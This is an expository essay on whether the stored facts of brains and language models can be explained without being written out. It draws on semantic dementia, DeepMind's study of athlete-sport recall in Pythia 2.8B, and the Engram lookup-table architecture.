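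An average is enough for a law, but not for predicting what one woman will do. To predict how long she takes to confirm that Napoleon was an emperor, the model needs the number of facts she has linked to Napoleon and the strength of each link. It also needs to include whether she believes he was an emperor if it is to predict which button she presses. Someone who thinks whales are fish could confirm "A whale is a fish" by the same search that other people use for sharks. Lewis and Anderson averaged the times of correct answers only, which makes sense for a study of retrieval but means that a sincere false belief would have shown up in their data as an error.

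Semantic dementia comes close to separating the store from the procedures. It damages mainly the front part of the temporal lobes, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean and what things are. They still speak fluently and grammatically for a long time, and many can describe what they did last week. Patients who no longer know what a camel is tend to fail both at naming a picture of one and at matching the picture to the word, which suggests that the knowledge is lost rather than just hard to reach.

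Reading aloud is a small example of the same thing. Patients can usually pronounce *mint*, which follows English spelling rules, but many rhyme *pint* with it, because no rule gives the pronunciation of *pint* and readers must store it. Someone who knew only the spelling rules would predict the patients' mistake, but would wrongly expect healthy readers to make it too.

The losses do follow a pattern, in which knowledge of very general categories survives brain damage best. A patient may still know that a camel is an animal when he can't tell it from a horse. Murphy and colleagues describe a neural network by Rogers and McClelland that addresses this. The network represents a canary as a pattern of activity across units that it also uses for other things. Knowledge of what canaries share with other animals is plausibly harder to destroy than knowledge of what sets them apart. Such a model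 explains why knowledge fades in a certain order without listing what a patient knows, but it can't show whether a particular patient still knows what a stove is for.

### How much a person knows

If predicting what a person will do requires knowing the facts she has learned, it would help to know how many there are. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that a person stores about 1.5 megabytes of information while learning a language, roughly the plain text of a long novel. Most of this is word meanings, and very little is syntax. So the rules of a language are compact, which fits the algorithms-only view, but they are a tiny part of what a speaker has learned.

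Knowledge of the world is harder to measure. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and guess that they know certainly more than a few bytes and possibly megabytes about each one. At ten bytes per category the total is 0.3 megabytes, and at one megabyte per category it is 30 gigabytes, which is 100,000 times as much. This range is too wide for any figure within it to support an argument.

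Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends less on the amount of information than on whether it can be compressed. A million digits of pi take up a lot of paper, but a short program can produce them all, and anyone who understands the program understands where the digits come from. Tic-tac-toe, with its three rules, is similarly compressible. To show why Go is different, they count its games. Reasonable games alone, with perhaps 800 moves and 100 choices at each, number about $10^{1600}$. A hint that rules out half of them still leaves $5 \times 10^{1599}$. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity, and they expect a system that handles many such problems to be even harder to compress.

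They then argue that the complexity comes from the world. Nobody is born knowing what balloons are made of, or that there is a famous song about red ones, so a system that can deal with the world's many peculiarities must have learned them. Scientists do have good models of what the brain does where the world is simple, such as the reflex that moves your eyes to keep your gaze steady when your head turns. But no short description can reproduce what a brain does when it recognises balloons, because the description would have to include what the brain has learned about them.

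Their evidence from artificial networks supports the same conclusion. Researchers tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but couldn't readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. The smaller networks were no easier for a person to understand.

Many neuroscientists hope for something in between, like the physics of gases, where temperature and pressure predict a good deal about a gas even though nobody can describe its every atom. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison fails for brains. Gas atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. They allow that a rough model of this middle kind may make useful predictions, but they argue that it can't perform the task being modeled. Anderson's theory of recall, for example, predicts delays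 rather well from a few assumptions about activation, but it can't be used to answer questions about Napoleon until somebody adds the facts.

### Explaining how a system learns

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscience should study how the brain develops and how experience changes it, and stop expecting a readable account of what experience has put there. They compare this to explaining an image-recognition network. The code that defines and trains the network takes fewer than 100 lines and specifies the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function, which is the formula that scores the network's mistakes. Students can understand all of this in an ordinary course. The training data can't be explained in the same way, so researchers who publish a network just say where the data are.

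Lillicrap and Kording expect the inherited part of the brain to be compact because a human genome holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits. That is 750 megabytes, 500 times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for language, so the limit alone doesn't show that the inherited part is smaller than the learned part. Lillicrap and Kording's argument also needs two further points, which they make: the genome is highly redundant, and most of it doesn't code for anything in the brain. They admit, though, that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts convey.

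Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, thinks it is too early to give up on trained networks. Researchers have trained networks that work as well as full-sized ones with a fraction of the weights, and in one study they could predict up to 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%. Lindsay thinks these results suggest that shorter and perhaps more understandable descriptions exist. However, a network can lose most of its weights and remain just as hard to understand.

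Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out a better description either. They say a useful one would let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. Later researchers have found interpretable features inside a trained language model, which weakens the claim that only the learning process can be communicated. But this finding doesn't meet Lillicrap and Kording's standard, because recognising the parts of a network is far from being able to write one.

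Suppose, though, that the proposal succeeds completely and we know exactly how people learn. Two twins have brains that follow the same plan and change by the same rules, but years ago someone told one of them that a certain poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. The same theory of learning applies to both, so we can't use it alone to predict which twin might eat the mushroom. We also need to know what each twin believes, or at least what each has experienced.

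Lillicrap and Kording could answer that their scheme includes a person's experience, since it consists of learning rules together with data. In a network, the rules and data do determine the result, but repeating the training exactly only produces a second network with the same weights, which is as hard to understand as the first. They also say that nobody can communicate the data. You could describe every photograph in ImageNet to a friend, and she still wouldn't grasp the collection as a whole. For a person, there isn't even a record of the data. Lindsay hopes that statistics might one day summarise a dataset, so that an explanation of vision wouldn't have to include every picture. That may work for edges and textures, which recur in millions of images, but a summary of what people generally hear about mushrooms would leave out the one thing somebody told the twin.

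Their stronger reply is that a trained network alone is of little use beyond the task it already does, whereas someone who knows the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function can build variants, train them for other tasks and predict what a change will do. This is a good argument, and it explains why engineers have made so much progress with networks whose contents they can't read. It applies best to teaching a system something new. A teacher who understands how children learn can teach French to a whole class without asking what each child believes. But to correct a boy who thinks whales are fish, she first has to find out that he thinks so, and for that she only needs to ask him about whales.

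## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published *Fact Finding*, an attempt to explain neuron by neuron how Pythia 2.8B looks up which sport an athlete plays. The team explained most of what happens before and after the lookup, but not the lookup itself. It then argued that the lookup may be nothing more than a list of facts. If that is right, nobody can explain this step of the algorithm without writing the facts out.

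Pythia 2.8B is a small open model with 2.8 billion weights. The researchers gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", after a worked example about Tiger Woods and golf. Every athlete tested played baseball, basketball or American football. The researchers started with a longer list from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They point out that this filter can mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, it would get about 333 right. They set the threshold at 50% to keep most such guesses out.

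### The reduced circuit

To trace the answer back through the model, the researchers replaced the output of one part at a time with its output for an athlete in a different sport, and measured how much the prediction changed. At the last token of the prompt, only a few attention heads had much effect. (An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which moves its own information between positions.) These heads mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport must already have been represented there. The most important was head 20 in layer 16. It does little more than take a weighted sum of the information it moves, so the researchers could build a three-way classifier from its weights and replace everything from layer 16 onwards with that classifier. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

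The same classifier could identify the sport much earlier, with about 90% accuracy after layer 6. The researchers then removed what else they could by deleting the text before the name and replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with constant averages. They later did the same with the output of MLP layer 1.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, because of how the team chose the athletes |
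| Classifier in place of layer 16 onwards | 98% |
| Also no earlier text and no attention from layer 2, with the lookup running to layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the lookup stopping at layer 6 | 85% |
| Also no MLP layer 1 | 81% |

In the final circuit, two attention layers combine the tokens of an athlete's name. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then turn the combined name into activations from which the classifier can identify the sport. When a name has two tokens, such as "Michael Jordan", combining them amounts to adding a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. On a filtered set of two-token names, the five MLP layers produced the right sport 86% of the time.

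The model's activations represent an athlete's sport even when its only input is the athlete's name. The team therefore suggests thinking of these activations as a multi-token embedding. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. "Michael Jordan" has no embedding of its own because it is two tokens, so the early layers produce the equivalent, a set of activations in which *plays basketball*, *is an athlete* and other attributes each have a direction. The team studied only athletes' sports in detail and presents the wider idea as an extrapolation. It expects more complicated recall, such as chaining several facts, to work differently.

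Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how the same model retrieves a stored fact. They found several mechanisms whose effects add up. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads respond to the Colosseum and push up *Italy* and *Rome*, whatever the question, while others respond to the word "country" and push up *Italy*, *Spain* and other countries, whatever the subject. Only *Italy* gets support from both. A side effect is that heads misfire, so *basketball* gets a boost even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. This is the sort of explanation we would expect on the algorithms-only view. It applies to the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower alike, and it even predicts a type of mistake, but nobody could use it to work out where the Colosseum is.

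### Two hypotheses about the lookup

That left the five MLP layers. They can't treat the two parts of a name separately, because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball and this is no reason to think that a Michael Duncan does. The network has to respond to the combination. A single neuron can do that:

$$\text{ReLU}(\textit{is Michael} + \textit{is Jordan} - 1)$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron that adds 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", then subtracts 1, gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for Michael Jordan and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for Michael Smith. Using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team's first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, was that each neuron recognizes several athletes. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to an unknown Tim Jordan, but each athlete would have many neurons,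 each shared with different people, so the errors would average out.

Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed. The five layers should work side by side, but cutting the connections between them hurt performance, especially the connections from layer 2. The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, but for nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact said almost nothing about its importance for another. Lastly, the neurons that pass the sport on should be the ones that detect the combination. To test this, the team compared average responses, written $E$, to names with both parts, one part or neither:

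$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{neither})$$

A neuron that responds only to the combination scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that adds up the two parts scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the total effect arose in the neurons that pass the sport on, so earlier neurons must have produced much of it. The researchers were wary of relying on this last experiment because it involved many subjective choices.

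Their second hypothesis was hash and lookup. In computing, a hash function scrambles its input so that similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The first few layers would turn every name, famous or not, into a scrambled code, and the later layers would map codes to sports. Scrambling would serve a purpose. As long as a name is the sum of two parts, any weighted sum $f$ that a neuron takes of its input obeys

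$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

A neuron that responds to both basketball players must also respond to at least one of the made-up names. Once the names are scrambled, the equation no longer holds.

The strong form of the hypothesis implies that the scrambling layers contain no information about sports, so a classifier trained to guess the sport from their output should do no better than chance, which is 33%. Its accuracy was about 50% from the summed name tokens alone, and rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also gave stronger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, whereas a pure hash would show no such difference.

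The layers do scramble, though. The team used a scale on which 0 means that the equation above still holds and 1 means that "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" look like any two unrelated names. Most layers' outputs scored about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for layers with randomly shuffled weights, so training seems to have made the layers better at scrambling. The team was left with a weaker hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly scramble but also contain some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. This fits the evidence, but they found it extremely hard to think of a result that would refute it.

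The team found one neuron in layer 5 that seems to be part of the lookup. It responds more to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time, but it also responds to the word "External" in "External links" on Wikipedia pages. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team essentially gave up on explaining the five layers.

### The argument from pure memorisation

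In a later part of the series, Google DeepMind uses a distinction between microfeatures and macrofeatures to argue that the failure should not have been surprising. A microfeature, such as *is Michael Jordan*, describes one example or a few closely related ones. A macrofeature, such as a vertical edge in a picture, is common to many examples and could help with new ones.

The argument concerns pure memorisation, in which old cases are no help with new ones beyond showing how common each answer is. It runs as follows:

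1. A pure memorisation task has no macrofeatures that help to find the answer. If it had any, a network could use them on new cases, and the task wouldn't be pure memorisation.
2. Whatever a network computes on the way to the answer is therefore either an irrelevant macrofeature or some mixture of microfeatures.
3. A circuit explanation needs intermediate steps that mean something and help to account for the answer. An irrelevant macrofeature, such as *first name is George*, doesn't account for it. A mixture of microfeatures means nothing beyond the list of its ingredients.
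4. So no circuit explanation is possible, except in the limiting case where someone writes out the whole table of inputs and outputs.

Suppose a neuron's output is 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. You can describe the neuron exactly as 3 × *is LeBron James* + 1 × *is Aaron Judge* and so on, and the network's answer as a sum of such lists. An exact description like this exists for any network on a finite set of inputs. If the network recognises pictures, somebody may notice that all the high numbers belong to images with a vertical edge on the left, and replace the list with that description. Memorised facts have no such pattern, so the list can't be replaced in this way.

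The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers. Although the team knew all the data, these networks were no easier to interpret. The team left the experiments out of the series because all the results were negative.

Recalling real facts is rarely pure memorisation. Most English plurals end in "s", but you have to memorise "children". The team calls this memorisation with rules of thumb. The dementia patients who rhymed *pint* with *mint* had kept a rule of thumb but lost an exception to it. Athletes' sports are a mild case, because some surnames hint at a sport, and perhaps a name's region of origin does too. Researchers can look for macrofeatures behind such hints, and the argument applies to whatever the hints don't explain.

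The argument rules out meaningful intermediate steps, but not every kind of structure. The team mentions that each neuron might make a weak prediction of its own and the network adds these up, which would be a fact about how the lookup is organised. Whenever an experiment refuted one idea like this, several similar ones survived. The researchers also admit that 1,500 facts were few for 50,000 neurons, so their data could fit many accounts. Their failure to find structure is therefore weaker evidence than the argument.

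### Writing out the table

If the table is the only full explanation, it helps to know how big it is. When three sports are equally common, each athlete's sport takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits to record, so the whole table takes

$$1500 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2380 \text{ bits}$$

That is just under 300 bytes, or two or three sentences of English. This assumes the reader already has the names in a fixed order. Spelling out the names would add less than 20 kilobytes. The sports take fewer bits if one is more common than the others, or if some names contain hints. The five MLP layers contain roughly 250 million weights, although these presumably do much besides recognising athletes.

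The table is short enough to read in an afternoon, but it fails Lillicrap and Kording's test for an explanation because it has no regularities that anyone could use to shorten it.

The reduced circuit gives the wrong sport for about one athlete in seven, so an accurate table has to record the circuit's outputs rather than the athletes' true sports. That table would still cover only 1,500 names. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token combinations, and the five layers produce some output for each of them. Recording one of three sports for every combination would take about 500 megabytes, roughly as much as the layers' weights take at two bytes per weight. The table can be as small as 300 bytes only because someone has already chosen these athletes as the inputs that matter.

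### Treating the lookup as a black box

The team recommends treating the early layers as a black box and studying what their outputs represent and how later layers use them. Researchers already treat the embedding of a single token, such as "Jordan", as an entry in a table without asking how it came about. The team proposes doing the same for whole names, and a later model called Engram does part of this lookup with an actual table. Treating names this way is useful because the names of known people and places form a much smaller set than all possible texts. There are far too many texts for it to help to call an entire language model a lookup table from texts to next words.

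The team gives two further reasons. It expects most of the computation that matters for safety questions to happen in the middle and later layers, which use the facts as inputs. The early layers also hardly respond to the text before the name, so they could be doing little in this task except supplying facts. The researchers still count their failure as meaningful evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering a whole model.

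The team's recommendation differs somewhat from the algorithms-only view. The team does not explain part of the retrieval algorithm, the mechanism that gets from a name to a sport, and its proposed study includes content, such as the presence of *plays basketball* at Michael Jordan's name. A researcher who follows the recommendation will learn some of the facts without learning how the model finds them.

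The team acknowledges that without understanding the mechanism, it might be hard to verify that you have found all the facts these layers inject. They suggest measuring how much of the model's performance the known facts restore on a representative set of texts. If the model predicts nearly as well when only those facts replace the layers' output, you have found most of what it uses. This is a reasonable check for common facts, but the score is an average, so a fact that comes up once in a million texts could be missing without visibly affecting it. Ruling out a rare but dangerous answer would require a different check.

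One reader who commented on the study gave canary strings as an even purer example of memorisation. A canary string is a random series of characters that people put into a document so that they can tell later whether a model trained on it. These strings have no macrofeatures, yet language models can often reproduce them. The commenter hoped that no interesting cognition depends much on uninterpretable memorisation of this kind. If so, for any dangerous capability, we might recognise the circuits that build on the stored facts without knowing how the model stores them or what they all are. That seems plausible for a capability like planning, which needs a procedure, but less so for a weapon recipe, where the stored text itself is dangerous.

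*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the stronger claim that we want to explain how a neural network generalises. According to the paper, a network picks up regularities from its training data, and a good explanation exposes the resulting structure. Networks also memorise some answers, but the paper suggests that explaining those probably wouldn't reveal much about generalisation. By this standard, an explanation can leave out the table of sports and still be complete. But that depends on asking how the network generalises. If someone asks instead why the model completed a sentence about Babe Ruth with "baseball", the row for Babe Ruth is a large part of the answer.

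### Looking inside the box

Research on larger models supports part of the DeepMind picture. In experiments by Hochman and colleagues, the models usually finished processing the name early, after layer 5 on average in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. But about 80% of the facts also had backup routes, which finished around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the first part of one route also worked with the last part of the other. It is therefore harder to say where the box ends, since a box around the early layers could miss others that can supply the same fact. It is unknown whether the models ever use these backups in normal operation.

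The DeepMind team had considered whether a network might use one neuron per person, which would be easy to interpret, but thought this would be too inefficient. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found something close to it. They took 200 well-known people, places and other entities and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. When they multiplied the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12 by their measure, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at almost 1.0. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

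They also tried the reverse, replacing a name in a question with "X" and switching on that name's neuron at the same position. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely tokens. Switching on the right neuron produced a correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 2% for some other entity's neuron. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron as the correct spelling.

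This weakens the claim that there is nothing meaningful between a name and a fact. *Is Barack Obama* is a microfeature if the only task is to name one thing about him. Once a model has to recognise him under several spellings and answer many questions about him, the feature is useful across all those inputs, so it makes sense for a network to represent it. The pure memorisation argument still holds for the next step, from the person to the fact, because you can't work out whom Obama married from knowing which neuron stands for him.

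It is unclear how common such neurons are. Yona and colleagues got weaker results in the six other models they tested, and their clearest cases involve famous entities. Hochman and colleagues looked for a point on each route where they could recover the entity's full name from the activations. They found one on only 13% of the main routes in LLaMA and 9% in Qwen, so a model may often reach a fact without first forming a clear representation of the entity.

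Other researchers have followed the team's advice and studied how models use facts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how an 18-layer model gets from the Michael Jordan prompt to "basketball". Early features respond to particular tokens and later ones to broader subjects. Their method requires training a second network to find the features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that the model's ordinary neurons can be used instead. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons account almost completely for the choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "the parents are".

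Verb agreement follows a rule, but Arora and colleagues also asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires two facts. They traced the model's answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of their 50 questions of this kind, turning down one neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is an example of selective reading, since the researchers could see that the model was using the fact that Dallas is in Texas without listing any other cities. But the circuit is specific to the input, so a question about another city requires a new one. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

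### Building a fact store by hand

A different way to find out how a network could store facts is to write the weights oneself. *MLPs are Hebbians* starts from an old design that keeps every fact in a single grid of weights. Each fact has a key vector $k$, for instance for a name, and a value vector $v$, for instance for a sport. The grid $W$ is the sum of all the pairs:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$$

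To look up a name, you multiply the grid by its key. If all keys have length 1, the result is

$$W k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j \,(k_j \cdot k_i)$$

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from every other fact, in proportion to how much that fact's key overlaps with the requested key. If two keys overlap by 0.1, the wrong value is added at a tenth of its full strength. The MLP layer that the paper constructs approximately squares the overlaps, which reduces this to a hundredth. The layer needs no training, and the number of facts it can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of weights, which is about as fast as information theory allows.

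This is a short and complete explanation of a lookup, though someone still has to fill in every $v_j$. It describes how the lookup is organised, which the pure memorisation argument did not explain, and it doesn't need any meaningful intermediate steps.

A design that matches the capacity of trained networks may still work differently from them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) presents another design whose capacity grows at the same rate as that of trained layers, which stores the answers in compressed form and then decodes them. Researchers have also hand-written small networks that memorise random labels for pairs of tokens. When required to be 90% accurate, these networks held about a tenth as many facts as trained networks of the same size, though the number grew with size at nearly the same rate. But the hand-written networks mark each label by keeping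 certain neurons inactive, whereas the trained ones seem to use patterns of active neurons.

*MLPs are Hebbians* also reports a test like van Melle's with MYCIN's rules. In a small transformer built for the purpose, the researchers replaced the MLP layer that held the facts with one that held a changed set. The transformer then gave the new answers for the changed facts and the old answers for the rest, with almost no errors. Earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when the researchers changed a tenth of the facts. The swap works because the facts had a layer of their own. In Pythia, by contrast, even the neuron that picks out baseball players also has something to do with the links at the bottom of a Wikipedia page.

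## Engram: a language model with a built-in lookup table

Training left Pythia's facts and the machinery for finding them in the same weights, whereas Engram has a separate table from the start. Cheng, Tian and colleagues, a team from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, presented it in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They wanted to make models more efficient, not easier to explain. An ordinary transformer, like Pythia, takes several layers to piece together a familiar name. When other researchers translated a model's activations at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into English, the first two layers came out as a country in the United Kingdom, the fourth as a royal title, and only the sixth as Diana herself. Cheng and colleagues consider this wasteful, because the result never changes and the model could look it up.

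### Following a name into the table

One of their examples is "Alexander the Great". Assume for simplicity that each word is one token. When the model reaches "Great", it goes through these steps:

1. It converts the tokens to a standard form, so that "Great" and "great" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens to about 99,000.
2. It takes the last two tokens, "the great", and the last three, "alexander the great". Runs of tokens like these are n-grams.
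3. It hashes each n-gram, using fixed arithmetic on the tokens' ID numbers to get a row number. There are almost 10 billion possible pairs, too many to give each its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one. To limit the confusion, the model uses eight hash functions for the pair and eight for the triple, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.
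4. It fetches the 16 rows and joins them into one long vector, $e$.
5. It compares $e$ with the context to compute a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
6. It multiplies the retrieved content by the gate and adds the result to the residual stream. The later layers then carry on as usual.

Up to the fourth step, only the last few words matter. The model fetches the same 16 rows for "Alexander the Great" in a biography of the king and in a review of the Iron Maiden song. The context comes in through the gate. The model multiplies $e$ by two learned grids of weights to get a key, $k = W_K e$, which it uses only for the comparison, and a value, $v = W_V e$, which is the content it may add. If $h$ stands for the activations at the current position, the gate is

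$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h) \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and the model adds $\alpha v$. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, the dot measures how far the two vectors point the same way, $d$ is the number of entries in each, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Vectors at right angles give a gate of 0.5. With $d = 2560$, as in the main model, a small tilt is enough to open or close it. Leaving aside some learned scaling factors, the number inside $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{2560} \approx 50.6$ times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A cosine of 0.05 therefore gives a gate of 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07.

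The main model does this in layers 2 and 15. By layer 2, attention has run once, so $h$ already contains some information about the rest of the text. The model keeps four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate in each of these layers, so every token has eight gates. Cheng and colleagues found that gates opened widely at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". However, they displayed only the gates that best fitted this pattern, and note that not every stream's gates were interpretable.

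Google DeepMind had suspected that Pythia's early layers hash names and then look them up. Engram's engineers wrote its hash function, so nobody has to infer it from experiments. Training sets the numbers in the lookup table's rows, as it does the model's other weights.

### Switching the table off

The tables hold 5.7 billion of the trained model's 26.7 billion weights. To see what they contribute, Cheng and colleagues set the tables' output to zero. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual benchmarks, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It kept 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the prompt includes the passage with the answer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tables are the model's main store of factual knowledge.

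The Engram paper also warns that the model never ran without its tables in training, so removing them for this test may add noise, especially on tasks that mix several abilities. It therefore focuses on the two kinds of benchmark that were most and least affected, which makes the division look sharper than it would across all the benchmarks.

The test also can't show that these facts need a table. The team trained a model of the same size without tables, and it scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, close to Engram's 50.7%. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. With its tables turned off, Engram keeps 29% of its score, which is only about 15%. Ordinary weights can evidently hold most of these facts. Engram's backbone, the part of the model outside the tables, presumably didn't learn them because the tables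 already supplied them.

In September 2026 DeepSeek put Engram into a much larger model that it released to the public. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion weights in tables and 552 billion in the backbone, and it looks up runs of four tokens as well as two and three. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row of its tables to zero, and did the same with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba with a similar table. The share of the original score that remained depended heavily on the benchmark:

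| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 30% | 67% |
| NQ-open (questions people typed into a search engine) | 71% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 83% | 87% |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 91% | 95% |

On TriviaQA, DeepSeek's released model kept 83% of its score, while the earlier one kept 29%. The released model has a far larger backbone and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 262 billion, which may be why it stores more of the common facts outside the tables. Its tables matter most for rare facts. When Chen and colleagues compressed the rows to about one bit per number, accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.24 percentage points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.51 for the most popular.

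One of the questions was who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess with its full tables, but answered Ellen Gilchrist with the compressed ones. The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The rows for "The" came up about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, while those for the three "Pianoplayers" tokens came up at most 15 times.

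It is still unclear whether those rows hold facts about the novel or only identify it so that the backbone can supply the facts. Blanking the rows would lead to wrong answers either way, and the model fetches the same rows whether it is asked who wrote the novel or when it came out. Cheng and colleagues describe the tables both as a store of knowledge and as a shortcut for recognising names, and both descriptions may be true.

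### Changing a fact by changing rows

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, changed individual facts by altering only the table's rows. To change Alex's workplace from Lab M to Lab N, for example, they first search for a change to the retrieved vector that makes the model answer "Lab N" to several wordings of the question. They then find changes to the rows that together produce that change in the vector, penalizing changes more heavily in rows that many other texts use.

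Editing a fact requires several wordings because the table is indexed by words rather than by facts. If "Alex" is one token, then "of Alex" and "does Alex" lead to different rows, and an edit to one set may not affect the other. On CounterFact, a standard test of such edits, the method succeeded 99.5% of the time on the prompts it had edited and 97.0% on new wordings. The score for leaving other facts unchanged fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a similar method for storing facts about a particular user and reports that it had almost no effect on how well the model predicted unrelated text.

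These edits show that a row can carry a specific fact about someone, not just the person's identity. They don't show that the old fact was in the same rows, because a new row might override something the backbone stores. Cai and colleagues also didn't have to read any rows, since they worked backwards from the answer they wanted.

### Better reasoning from a table of phrases

If the tables did nothing but supply facts, adding them should have helped mainly with factual questions. Cheng and colleagues found larger gains on several reasoning benchmarks. The two models in this comparison have the same number of weights and use the same number for each token:

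| Benchmark | Without tables | With tables | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| CMMLU | 57.9 | 61.9 | 4.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

Scores on Chinese exam questions rose more than scores on mathematics, so the pattern isn't uniform. But scores rose least on PopQA and TriviaQA, the two benchmarks closest to pure recall.

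Cheng and colleagues think that the tables help with reasoning by doing work the early layers would otherwise do. Activations at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without tables, so Engram has more layers left for the rest of the problem. The tables also do some of the linking between neighbouring words, which leaves attention free for distant ones. On a test of finding several items hidden in a long text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97.0%. This gain would be unexpected if the table only answered factual questions.

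To find out how large the tables should be, the team held the total number of weights fixed and varied how the weights that aren't used for a given token were divided between tables and experts. Giving the tables about 20–25% of these weights worked best at both training budgets they tried. A model that gave them about 60% was roughly as good as one with no tables, and beyond that the loss of experts outweighed the benefit. Because the experts can store facts too, this result shows the best use of a fixed number of weights, not what share of a model's learning is facts. When the team kept the backbone the same and added rows to the tables, predictions kept improving steadily.

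A model may also make no use of its table. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models with hashed n-gram tables whose gates closed during training. By the end, the average gate value was at most 0.0141, and removing the tables barely affected performance. The report suggests two causes: earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens, and rare phrases had to share rows with common ones because each table had only about 1.7 million rows. A box labelled "memory" in a model's diagram is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores its facts.

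### A known algorithm and unreadable rows

Engram is close to an ideal case for the algorithms-only view. The procedure for finding and weighting rows takes a few lines of code, and anyone with the code can work out which rows a phrase selects without running the model. But the code doesn't show whom the model will name as the author of *The Pianoplayers*. It also covers only part of the retrieval algorithm, because the backbone still has to turn the retrieved vector into the name "Anthony Burgess". The backbone learned how to do this in training, and that step is no better understood than in other models.

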